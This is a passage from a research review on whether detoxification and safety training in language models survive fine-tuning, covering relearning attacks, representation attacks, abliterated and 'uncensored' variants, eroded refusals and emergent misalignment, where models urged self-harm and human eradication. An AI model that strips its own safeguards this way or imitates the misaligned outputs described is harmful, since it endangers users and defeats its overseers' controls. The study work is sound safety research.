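| DPO | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
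| RMU | 0.215 | 0.253 | 0.204 | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.438 | 0.124 | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 |
| **Gemma 2B**, original | 0.208 | – | – | 0.486 | – | – |
| REPO | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.089 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| NPO | 0.247 | 0.255 | 0.249 | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 |
| DPO | 0.146 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| RMU | 0.206 | 0.329 | 0.212 | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 |
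| Circuit breakers | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.421 |

Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples made GPT-2 Medium more toxic whichever method had detoxified it, but by very different amounts. On web prompts, the recovery fraction, which is the share of the detoxification that the ten examples undid, was 0.29 for REPO, 0.46 for DPO, 0.52 for NPO, 0.67 for RMU and 1.91 for circuit breakers.

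On familiar prompts, REPO's models ended up less toxic mostly because they started less toxic. Toxicity on these prompts rose by 0.053 after REPO, 0.056 after DPO and 0.059 after NPO. These rises are practically the same, given that they are averages of three runs with no measure of spread. The rises on Gemma were also similar, at 0.025 for REPO and 0.023 for DPO. On the web prompts, however, toxicity rose less after REPO than after DPO, by 0.088 compared with 0.133 on GPT-2 Medium and by 0.042 compared with 0.060 on Gemma. So REPO did more to limit the spread of the new abuse to unfamiliar prompts than to stop the model from learning it.

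On GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, REPO also starts relearning with lower toxicity than the other methods. Detoxification cut toxicity on familiar prompts from 0.282 to 0.096 with REPO, 0.139 with NPO, 0.151 with DPO and 0.153 with RMU. Sepahvand and colleagues then varied the relearning data from 10 to 50 toxic examples and from 100 to 500 clean ones, and toxicity stayed lower with REPO than with DPO or NPO throughout.

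Some of the competing methods worked poorly on Gemma even before relearning. On familiar prompts, NPO left the model more toxic than the original and RMU barely changed its score. Circuit breakers lowered the web score only from 0.486 to 0.412. Their near-zero rise after relearning on ten examples is therefore not evidence of durability, because there was little detoxification to undo. DPO is the only serious competitor to REPO on this model.

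On GPT-2 Medium, the circuit-breaker model ended at a toxicity of 0.678 on web prompts, above the 0.513 of the model that had never been detoxified. RMU on Gemma also overshot, reaching 0.579 against an original 0.486. Uncovering the old style should have returned toxicity only to about its old level, so the ten examples must have taught these models to be more abusive than they ever were, or at least abusive more often. The examples themselves are a likely cause, since the detector had steered them to be toxic. Some of the toxicity in the other rows may also be new, even where the recovery fraction is below 1.

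### Why the clean examples did so little

Retraining on clean examples restored almost none of GPT-2 Medium's toxicity. The largest rise was 0.015, for the NPO model on web prompts, and the RMU and circuit-breaker models became slightly less toxic. This counts against the idea that any change to the weights will bring back the toxic style.

This is a mild test, though, because the clean examples are the same continuations that DPO had trained the model to prefer and REPO had trained it to leave unchanged. Fine-tuning on them is close to further detoxification. Ordinary data from another source, such as instructions and answers, would be more informative.

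DPO on Gemma appears to be an exception, because clean examples raised the web score from 0.244 to 0.304, a quarter of the way back. But the published scores after clean and toxic examples are identical to three decimals on both sets of prompts, which is more likely to be a copying error than a real result.

A better-controlled experiment on image classifiers shows that fine-tuning on clean data can sometimes undo unlearning almost completely. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify small photographs, then used a range of unlearning methods to make them forget selected training images. For unusual pictures of aeroplanes, accuracy fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining training images raised it to nearly 100%. A control network that had never seen the unusual aeroplanes stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the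 unlearned networks must have kept information they had supposedly forgotten.

With typical images, however, the unlearned networks behaved much like the control. This makes sense, because a network can recognise a typical aeroplane from having seen other aeroplanes. Insults may be closer to typical images, since they share their grammar and much of their vocabulary with clean text.

### Removal or stronger suppression?

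Sepahvand and colleagues describe DPO and similar methods as "output suppressors" and present REPO as erasing the representations behind toxic text. Two of their other tests provide direct evidence on this distinction because they leave the weights unchanged, so they cannot teach the model anything through training.

One of these, the orthogonalization attack, finds the average difference between the original and detoxified models' representations of toxic text at each layer, then deletes that direction while the detoxified model runs. On GPT-2 Medium this raised REPO's web score from 0.206 to 0.308 and DPO's from 0.224 to 0.315, restoring about a third of the lost toxicity in each case. So REPO had left much of GPT-2's ability to produce toxic text in place, and it resisted this attack no better than DPO did. On Gemma the attack had almost no effect on either method. Because it also failed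 against DPO, its failure against REPO is not evidence that REPO removed that ability from Gemma.

The other test searches for a prefix that makes the detoxified model's internal states resemble the original's. On GPT-2 Medium, the prefix raised DPO's score from 0.224 to 0.660, but REPO's only from 0.206 to 0.208. This is REPO's best result, and it shows that REPO made the toxic style much harder to reach through the prompt. The rise in DPO's score shows that DPO had left the model fully able to write abuse, which fits what Lee, Bai and colleagues found inside the DPO-trained model.

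REPO moved the weights considerably further from the original than DPO or NPO did, especially in the later layers. Yet the weight vectors of the neurons most closely tied to toxicity kept almost the same direction as before. The larger change was in how strongly those neurons activate; according to the paper's appendix, toxic activations "are suppressed". This is hard to reconcile with erasure in the strict sense, and "weakened" seems a better word for what REPO did to these models. It also fits the partial return of toxicity after retraining on ten examples.

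REPO's durability may come partly from how far its weights move from the original model's. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned image classifiers resisted relearning better the further their weights were from the original network's, and they built new methods that deliberately increase this distance. REPO's distance comes partly from its objective, but Sepahvand and colleagues also trained it at five times DPO's learning rate on both GPT-2 Medium and Gemma. A DPO model trained at that higher rate might have held up better, though perhaps with some loss of fluency. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because RMU used the same rate as REPO on both models and retraining on ten examples undid far more of its detoxification.

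*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that the direction of a change also matters, because an attacker can most easily undo changes along the dominant directions of a model's representations, where the representations vary most. It proposes removing these directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning changes the minor directions instead. Nobody seems to have tried this method on toxic style.

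The comparison between methods suggests that how much toxicity ten examples bring back depends on how the developer removed it, so DPO's shallow suppression of toxicity is not a general property of language models. The study had no control model, so it can't establish whether the toxicity that returned after REPO was left over from before detoxification or learned from the ten examples.

The results also may not extend to chat models or stronger attacks. Sepahvand and colleagues chose small base models so that they could examine every layer, and left out the chat versions. Their models had therefore never learned to refuse requests or act as an assistant. The relearning was light, and REPO's inventors chose both the attacks and the settings for the competing methods. RMU also looked resistant to automated prompt attacks until other researchers adapted the attacks to it. No outside group has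 yet reported trying to break REPO.

Detoxification could be either easier or harder to undo in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that as models grew, RMU became easier to undo and performed worse relative to filtering the pretraining data. Its models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and the subject was medical knowledge, so the finding only suggests that success on a small model may not carry over to a larger one. For deceptive behaviour, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reversed the removal with a few dozen examples and describes existing methods as shallow.

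### Low scores from broken text

A detoxified model can also score well because it has stopped writing sensible English. Sepahvand and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small gave largely unintelligible answers to toxic prompts after RMU. Its perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a model) on toxic continuations rose from 18 to about 2,080, compared with 71 after REPO. Perspective doesn't penalize nonsense, so some of RMU's improvement came from incoherence rather than detoxification.

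The relearning test is harder to interpret when detoxification has reduced a model to gibberish. Fine-tuning on ten fluent insults then teaches the model to write English again as well as to insult people, and both effects raise the toxicity score. RMU's high recovery fraction may partly measure the return of fluency. Standard ability tests can miss the damage. Gemma scored 41.8% on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects before RMU and 41.1% after, because the exam contains no toxic prompts to trigger the gibberish.

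RMU also does little to reduce toxicity in larger models. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried an RMU-like objective on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then trained a separate probe at each of nine layers and pushed the representations of toxic text to be neutral with respect to every probe, which lowered toxicity by 6–24%. The direction that marks toxic text in Llama 3.1 changes considerably from layer to layer, so a method that works at one layer can leave the signal intact at others. Atil and colleagues did not run a relearning test.

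The clearest study of false detoxification concerns knowledge editing, a technique first used to correct facts, which alters a model's weights to change its response to one input at a time. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two editing methods on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One method, DINM, compares a model's internal states on safe and unsafe text to find where to edit. After editing with DINM, the models gave almost no unsafe answers to 50 adversarial prompts. But Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral did so because they repeated themselves almost constantly, as in one reply that was just the word "car" over and over. Of the models tested, only Qwen2 still gave meaningful answers.

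Dong and colleagues call this "pseudo-detoxification". As they strengthened the edits, unsafe answers steadily decreased and repetition increased. They recommend counting both as failures. They also applied edits for ten unsafe cases to each model, one after another. The number of failures fell steadily only for Llama 2, and even Qwen2 got worse after the eighth edit.

Despite the word "detoxification" in its title, the study measures whether a model responds safely to harmful requests, so it is more about compliance than abusive wording. The safety classifier agreed with human judges on at least 95% of answers, but the researchers checked it only on Qwen2, the model with the least repetition. Toxicity classifiers have the same blind spot. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a GPT-2 XL model trained on cleaned-up text gave somewhat shorter replies to toxic prompts, and some were empty, which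 avoids insults but doesn't show that the model has learned to be polite.

Even successful edits may not survive later fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues did not fine-tune their edited models, but *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested models with edited facts by fine-tuning them on unrelated common-sense data. In the worst case, LoRA fine-tuning cut the success rate of 1,000 edits to a version of Llama 2 from 93% to 50%. A few edits that had failed at first began to work after the fine-tuning.

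## Fine-tuning on ordinary data, in experiments and in published models

Most people who fine-tune a model do so for a particular task, such as answering customers or working in German, and their training data contains no abuse. If toxic style comes back anyway, the model probably didn't learn it from the new data. The relearning test on detoxified models reused clean text from the detoxification data, but other researchers have used much larger, unrelated datasets. These usually contain about 15,000 to 52,000 examples, so the results don't show what ten ordinary examples would do.

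### Toxicity after fine-tuning on Dolly

The main study of toxic wording is *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell. They trained each of six small aligned models from Google, Meta and Microsoft with LoRA for one pass over Dolly, a public dataset from the software company Databricks. Dolly has about 15,000 instructions and responses for tasks such as answering questions and summarising, and its makers did not intend it to contain anything toxic.

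They tested the models on 2,400 prompts. A thousand were a random sample of the half-sentences in *RealToxicityPrompts*, another thousand came from the same collection but had high scores for severe toxicity, and the remaining 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion. Each model wrote one continuation of up to 50 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. A continuation counted as toxic if a hate-speech classifier scored it above 0.5. The classifier is designed to detect abuse aimed at a group, such as an ethnicity or a religion, so it probably misses much ordinary swearing.

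The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs. The recovery fractions use these percentages in place of average toxicity scores. Microsoft has not released the base versions of its Phi models, so the table has no figures for those versions.

| Model | Base | Aligned | After Dolly | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, first generation (2 billion parameters) | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 1.97 |
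| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | −0.17 |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 | – |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 | – |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models. It rose most in the first-generation Gemma, from 1.5% to 14.6% on the severe prompts. Llama 2 produced ten fewer toxic outputs out of 2,400 after fine-tuning, a difference too small to mean anything.

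### Why this is not a simple return to the base model

If further training only eroded alignment, toxicity should rise towards the base model's rate and stop there. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 fit this prediction well. They ended with 13 and 14 fewer toxic outputs than their base models, which is close enough to call a full return.

The first-generation Gemma does not fit, because it ended far above its base model. As with the detoxified models that overshot, the fine-tuning must have added something. Llama 2 does not fit either, because the same training should have moved it towards 9.2%, but it did not move in that direction at all.

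Fine-tuning on Dolly can disturb the Llama 2 chat model's alignment. When Qi and colleagues trained all of the model's weights on Dolly, it began to comply with many harmful requests it had previously refused. Hawkins and colleagues used LoRA, a gentler method, which may account for part of the difference between the two results.

Llama 3.1's overall recovery fraction of 0.86 combines 0.69 on the severe prompts with 1.64 on the random prompts. The random-prompt figure is above 1 because the fine-tuned model wrote 28 toxic outputs per thousand and the base model only 21. These counts are small, so the figure could be noise, but the close overall match with the base model is still partly luck.

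Hawkins and colleagues offer two hypotheses for future work. The models may be forgetting their safety training, in which case each should drift towards its own base model's toxicity rate, or they may be picking up patterns from the new data, in which case they should all drift towards a similar rate. The published figures fit the second hypothesis better. The six models' toxicity rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before fine-tuning on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards. Among the four whose base models' rates are known, the model with the lowest base-model rate ended highest and the one with the highest ended lowest, the reverse of what we would expect if the models were forgetting their safety training.

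Four models with one training run each can't settle this. Fine-tuning the base models on Dolly too would be a useful control. If the first-generation Gemma's base version also rose to around 9%, the level would be due to Dolly, and prior alignment would hardly matter.

The test prompts may explain how harmless data could determine a model's rate of toxic output. Most are the first halves of sentences from the web, and a chat model may respond to one as an assistant would, by commenting on it or asking what the user wants. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the same model may be more likely to continue the text, and a hateful opening tends to have a hateful ending. Nobody has checked the outputs for this. If this explanation is right, alignment had suppressed hate speech, making it less likely without removing the models' ability to write it. But fine-tuning would have restored a tendency to continue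 the text, which need not match the base model's own behavior.

Llama 3.1 and the two Gemma models became more toxic after training on inoffensive examples, which is evidence that, at least in these models, the toxic style had not been completely removed.

### Variants that people publish and download

Hawkins and colleagues also tested 12 popular fine-tuned variants, two for each of the six aligned models, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Together these variants had over 60,000 downloads in a month, and none of their pages reported a safety evaluation.

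An "uncensored" Llama 2 wrote toxic text for 10.0% of the prompts, compared with 6.3% for the aligned model and 9.2% for the base model. A Gemma 2 variant modified to remove its refusals scored only 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for the aligned original. The researchers suggest that the two developers used different datasets, but the method may matter more. The Gemma variant is "abliterated", which usually means that its developer edited the weights to remove the internal direction behind refusal. Such an edit does not train the model on new text. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) accordingly puts abliterated models and uncensored fine-tunes in separate classes.

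The edit meant to remove refusal gave Gemma 2 a recovery fraction of 0.03, while fine-tuning on Dolly gave it 0.90. If the edit worked as intended, refusal was not what kept the model's toxicity down. However, the study did not test whether the edited model still refused harmful requests, and a half-sentence from the web seldom calls for a refusal.

The other variants' scores are hard to predict from their purpose. One Phi-3 variant scored 10.0%, almost three times the original's 3.5%. A first-generation Gemma tuned for customer support rose from 1.1% to 2.4%, and a Japanese version of Gemma 2 fell slightly to 0.4%. German and Chinese versions of Llama 3.1 did not differ clearly from the original overall, but on the severe prompts the German version scored lower (5.7%) and the Chinese version higher (10.2%) than the original (7.2%).

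Newer surveys cover more models but measure compliance with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 Hugging Face repositories whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had altered the model's safeguards. Together they had at least 43 million downloads. Twenty representative modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with an average of 19.2% for five unmodified models. Most developers of the modified models wanted them to comply, so the gap is weak evidence of what ordinary fine-tuning does by accident.

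In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested well-documented variants chosen from about 2,700 variants of four small models, including both ordinary fine-tunes and deliberately unsafe ones. Of seven variants of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, six were less safe than Meta's aligned version and one was safer. The changes ranged from 14.2 points worse to 6.2 points better. The variant labelled as abliterated lost only 1.9 points, which is a reason not to trust such labels. Variants of a small Qwen3 model showed no loss of safety on average.

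Results for medical models are just as mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 of them with general-purpose counterparts, and the medical model broke safety rules less often in exactly half the pairs. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), medical fine-tuning lowered Qwen3's safety score at both sizes tested, from 5.60 to 4.50 with 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 with 32 billion. The 12 variants in the 2024 study still seem to be the only published sample for toxic wording.

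### Refusals after fine-tuning on ordinary data

The best-known figures on refusal come from the same 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues broke safeguards with ten harmful examples. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Llama 2 chat model for one pass over Dolly and over Alpaca, a set of roughly 50,000 instructions and answers from Stanford. They trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct too, a dataset for teaching language models to discuss images. The table shows what share of the answers to their 330 harmful instructions received the worst score.

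| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Every dataset weakened refusal, but much less than 100 harmful examples had. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among the weaker categories for both models and all the datasets. Adding 250 examples of safe responses to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

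Later models behave similarly under some conditions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the Dolly experiment on Llama 3.1 and two larger Qwen2.5 models. The models' average harm scores rose substantially, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, found much less damage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with LoRA and stopped each run once the training loss had fallen to a set level. The original model gave harmful answers to adversarial prompts 18.8% of the time. Training on Alpaca raised this to 20.4%, and training on legal or cybersecurity questions raised it to 21.7%. Increases this small could come from different answers to a handful of prompts. Two harmful datasets raised the rate to 42.5% and 61.7%. Yet scores on separate tests of toxicity, honesty and gender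 bias barely changed across the fine-tuned models.

Dataset size is not a reliable guide to the risk. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews studies in which small, specially selected sets of harmless examples, some containing only about 100, also weakened refusals.

### When compliance and toxicity move separately

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured both in the same models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on Dolly and on a sample of Alpaca, with 14,624 examples in each. They made five passes over the data, saved the model after each pass, and repeated every run with five random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other random details. With a further experiment on answers the models wrote themselves, this produced 150 saved models. They tested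 these on 440 unsafe requests, and a separate model judged whether each response fulfilled the request.

Compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, and more passes either raised it further or left it high. After four passes over Dolly, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed and sampling. A difference of several points between two fine-tuned models may therefore be due to chance if each comes from a single run. This caveat applies to most of the studies above, including the toxicity study by Hawkins and colleagues.

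The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the experiments used the linked versions, part of the rise in compliance comes from base models learning to answer requests at all, and the results are weaker evidence that fine-tuning erodes alignment.

To measure toxicity, the researchers used Perspective to score the answers to requests for hate speech, excluding refusals. After training on Dolly, Mistral's average and maximum toxicity both rose. Llama's average hardly changed, although it was fulfilling more requests. When asked for insults to use against a relative, one Llama model wrote a bland remark about the economy that scored 0.04, while a Mistral model's answer scored 0.90. The judge counted both requests as fulfilled.

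Llama may have written more abuse than before, even though the average toxicity of its answers stayed the same. The scores exclude refusals, so a model that answers more requests for hate speech at the same average toxicity produces more toxic text.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern to Llama, fulfilling fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning than before. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service, and they suspect extra safeguards because the service's logs include a check against OpenAI's usage policies. But when the fine-tuned model did fulfil hate-speech requests, its answers could be more toxic than the original model's. After training on Dolly, it produced a death threat and a sexual insult, and the researchers saw nothing similar from the original. These cases are few because the model refused most requests, but a provider that checks only for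 refusals would miss them.

Fine-tuning on the same ordinary data can therefore raise compliance without making answers much more abusive, or make answers more abusive while compliance falls. It is hard to explain both results by saying that fine-tuning uncovers a single hidden, unaligned model, because compliance and abuse should then return together.

### Is the training too aggressive?

A simpler possible explanation for much of this damage is that fine-tuning moves the weights further than the task requires, which damages the model's ability to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues had already found that a higher learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and smaller batches of examples generally did more harm. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the loss of safety comes from poor training settings rather than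 an inherent conflict between safety and usefulness.

Training the Llama 2 chat model on Dolly with standard settings led it to answer 16.0% of harmful requests. Better-chosen settings lowered this to 4.6% and slightly improved the model's performance on a test of following instructions. Keeping a running average of the weights during training worked better still. The table compares the three approaches on three models trained on Dolly, showing the percentage of harmful responses to direct harmful requests and to prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

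| Model | Harmful requests: standard | Tuned settings | Averaged weights | Toxicity prompts: standard | Tuned settings | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

The case for tuned settings is strong for refusal, but for toxicity it depends on the model. Tuned settings roughly halved toxic responses in Qwen and cut them by two-fifths in Phi, but did not reduce them in Llama 2. LoRA also cut Llama 2's harmful answers, from 16.0% to 3.7%, but left its toxicity unchanged at 5.7%. The table does not include scores for the models before fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell how much of the remaining toxicity was caused by fine-tuning on Dolly.

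Kim and colleagues credit the averaging with keeping the model close to where it started. At each step it computes

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current set of weights, $\bar\theta_t$ the average and $\eta$ the share of the old average to keep. Their best results had $\eta = 0.25$. As written, the formula reduces the original weights' direct share of the average to $0.25^t$, which is below 0.1% after five steps. The method clearly worked, but holding on to the original weights can't be the reason unless each training step also starts from the average.

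Cleaner evidence comes from an experiment that used no training data, in which random noise was added to Llama 2's weights. Refusal collapsed at a noise level where the model's usefulness was declining only slowly. Refusal is therefore more fragile than general ability, and almost any sufficiently large change to the weights may damage it. The effect of noise on toxic wording was not reported.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, take the opposing view that gains in capability inevitably reduce safety, and derive theoretical limits on the trade-off. The two positions partly agree. Even with better settings, Qwen and Phi still answered 13% and 18% of the harmful requests, so some safety was lost. But in the theory, the loss also depends on how similar the new data is to the safety data, and with some datasets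 it can be close to zero. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a collection of detailed explanations, and it answered none of the harmful requests and followed instructions better than the model trained on Dolly.

### Forgetting, unfamiliar answers and format

Settings can't explain why fine-tuning on ORCA did no damage when fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca did, so the data must matter too. A common explanation for the damage is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one because nothing in the new training maintains it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusal as forgetting and applies remedies from research on that problem, many of which repeat old training material during the new training.

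Rehearsing safety examples during fine-tuning protects refusal. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a method that used safety examples to constrain each update cut Llama 2's harmful answers from 16.0% to 0.6%. This is weak evidence that forgetting caused the harmful answers, because safety examples would make almost any model refuse more. The same method left Llama 2 slightly more toxic, at 7.5% compared with 5.7%, so rehearsing refusals evidently doesn't preserve politeness.

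Refusal may also be suppressed rather than forgotten, in this case by fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data still recognise harmful requests as harmful, but have become more willing to respond to requests in general. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

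Fraser and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar answers cause the increase in compliance with unsafe requests. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but had Llama write the answers, then trained the same model on them. Compliance stayed far lower than after training on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, it fell below its starting level after one pass and ended slightly above it. They conclude that the newness of the content causes the increase and that the mechanics of fine-tuning matter little.

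The experiment doesn't separate those two things as well as it appears to. A model already assigns a high probability to its own answers, so the training loss starts low and the updates are small. It assigns a lower probability to Dolly's human-written answers, so training on them changes its weights more. The result therefore also fits Kim and colleagues' view that the size of the weight change is what matters. Training on unfamiliar answers while holding the total weight change to the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

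Kim and colleagues doubt that similarity to safety data explains ORCA's result. All three datasets had almost nothing in common with a public safety dataset, and ORCA, which scored highest, reached only 0.013 on a scale where 1 means identical. ORCA's results on refusal also do not guarantee similar results on toxicity. In the survey of published variants, a first-generation Gemma whose name refers to Orca data wrote toxic text for 6.7% of prompts, up from 1.1%, although its training data may have been quite different.

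The format of the training examples may also matter. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) separates harmful requests into a topic and a "style", meaning formatting and phrasing, such as a request for a list or a poem. Of 36 aligned models, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the topic alone. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 harmless examples that shared one such format. The model became much more compliant with harmful requests in that format, but the increase was smaller when they mixed in examples without it.

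This suggests that a model can learn to treat a familiar format as a sign that a request is harmless. That may help explain why instruction datasets weaken refusal, since harmful requests often have the same format as ordinary ones. The best protection was a small number of safety examples in the same format as the fine-tuning data. However, none of these formats is rude, and the experiments measured only compliance, so they do not show whether an abrasive style would spread in the same way.

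## Fine-tuning on crude but harmless language

If alignment merely suppresses the toxic style, fine-tuning on a little coarse language might bring back insults and contempt that the examples do not contain. Ordinary fine-tuning data can't be used to test whether crude language leads to worse behavior, because it is polite as well as harmless. Two experiments from 2025 used crude but harmless data instead. One trained a model on factual answers full of swear words, and the other on correct answers that mention excrement. Both were reported in informal, single-author posts on the forum LessWrong, so their designs are more useful than their exact figures.

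Both authors were following up a discovery called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had security holes. The model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated human eradication, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The usual test has eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values.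 An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

### Factual answers rewritten with swearing

In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, the pseudonymous author megasilverfist (2025) tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on text with frequent swearing. One model wrote short introductions to random Wikipedia topics, and another added the swearing while keeping the facts. Two models then checked each rewritten introduction and rejected any that added hostility towards the reader, contempt for a people or place, or speculation. About 2,000 passed both checks. Megasilverfist fine-tuned one copy of the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B on these and, as a control, another copy on the original versions.

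The two datasets did not match exactly because the control's training data included originals whose rewritten versions had failed the checks. The author doubts that this matters, and extra training on polite text is unlikely to explain why the control behaved better.

Training on swearing radically changed the model's manner. The author read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst and classed 10 as clearly malicious and 2 as selfish without malice. The control gave no malicious answers. Because these counts cover only the worst-rated answers, they don't give the overall rate of malicious answers. The review was also not blind, since the author could tell from the swearing which model wrote an answer, although family members spot-checked ten of the classifications.

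The author thought all 75 answers sounded like someone who swears a lot. When cast as ruler of the world, the model often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage and extreme wealth redistribution. Even its malicious answers resembled ordinary human nastiness more than the cartoonish villainy of models trained on insecure code. In the worst published example, the model used its one wish to ask the user to track down a woman who had left, describing her in degrading sexual terms.

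That answer matters for toxic style because the checks were meant to exclude hostility and contempt from the training data. The examples taught the model to swear, but the contempt probably came from pretraining, where swearing and abuse often occur together. Suppression would produce this kind of spillover. However, the author read only 30 of the training answers by hand, so some hostile ones may have slipped through. The author also did not compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, or with a model that had never seen abuse. A toxicity score would not help, because it would also count friendly swearing.

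### Judges that mark down swearing

The hand review was necessary because the automatic judge was unreliable. In a trial run of 200 answers, it gave low scores to some whose only fault was crude language. For example, a foul-mouthed but enthusiastic introduction to the Svalbard seed vault, written in reply to a bored user, scored 10 out of 100.

megasilverfist switched to a different judge model and told it explicitly that swearing was not misalignment. A check on 500 answers from the training material suggested that this reduced the bias without removing it. The new judge did better when swearing was the only difference between two answers, but still marked down a generally gruff or sassy tone. It gave 0 to a reply that asked a bored user, coarsely, what exactly was boring them, and 0 to a wish for an FBI file on a rock band.

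The author classified 63 of the 75 worst-rated answers as neither malicious nor selfish, so an automatic score alone would have greatly exaggerated how much misconduct the swearing caused. The judges' own alignment may explain this bias. The author found that several aligned models would not swear even when asked to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant, unless the request mentioned swearing directly.

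Judges also disagree for reasons unrelated to swearing. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on two harmless datasets, one of answers about excrement and one of unpopular tastes in art and music, and scored the same outputs in several ways. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that counted as misaligned. The first number in each range is the rate if a score exactly on a threshold does not count, and the second is the rate if it does.

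| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini, single score | GPT-4o mini, weighted average of possible scores | GPT-5 mini, single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about excrement | 3.2–6.8 | 4.5 | 5.2–7.2 |
| Unpopular tastes | 3.7–9.6 | 5.9 | 8.0–12.9 |

The weighted average is the most stable because it rarely lands exactly on a threshold. But changing the judge or scoring rule can still double a rate of this size, so small differences between studies mean little.

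### Correct answers about excrement

The answers about excrement come from *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025). Anthropic's Claude wrote 200 short, correct answers with a scatological theme. One, for instance, suggests that a farmer spread manure to improve crop yields. A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in the answers. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on this data in an afternoon and asked it the eight standard questions 200 times each.

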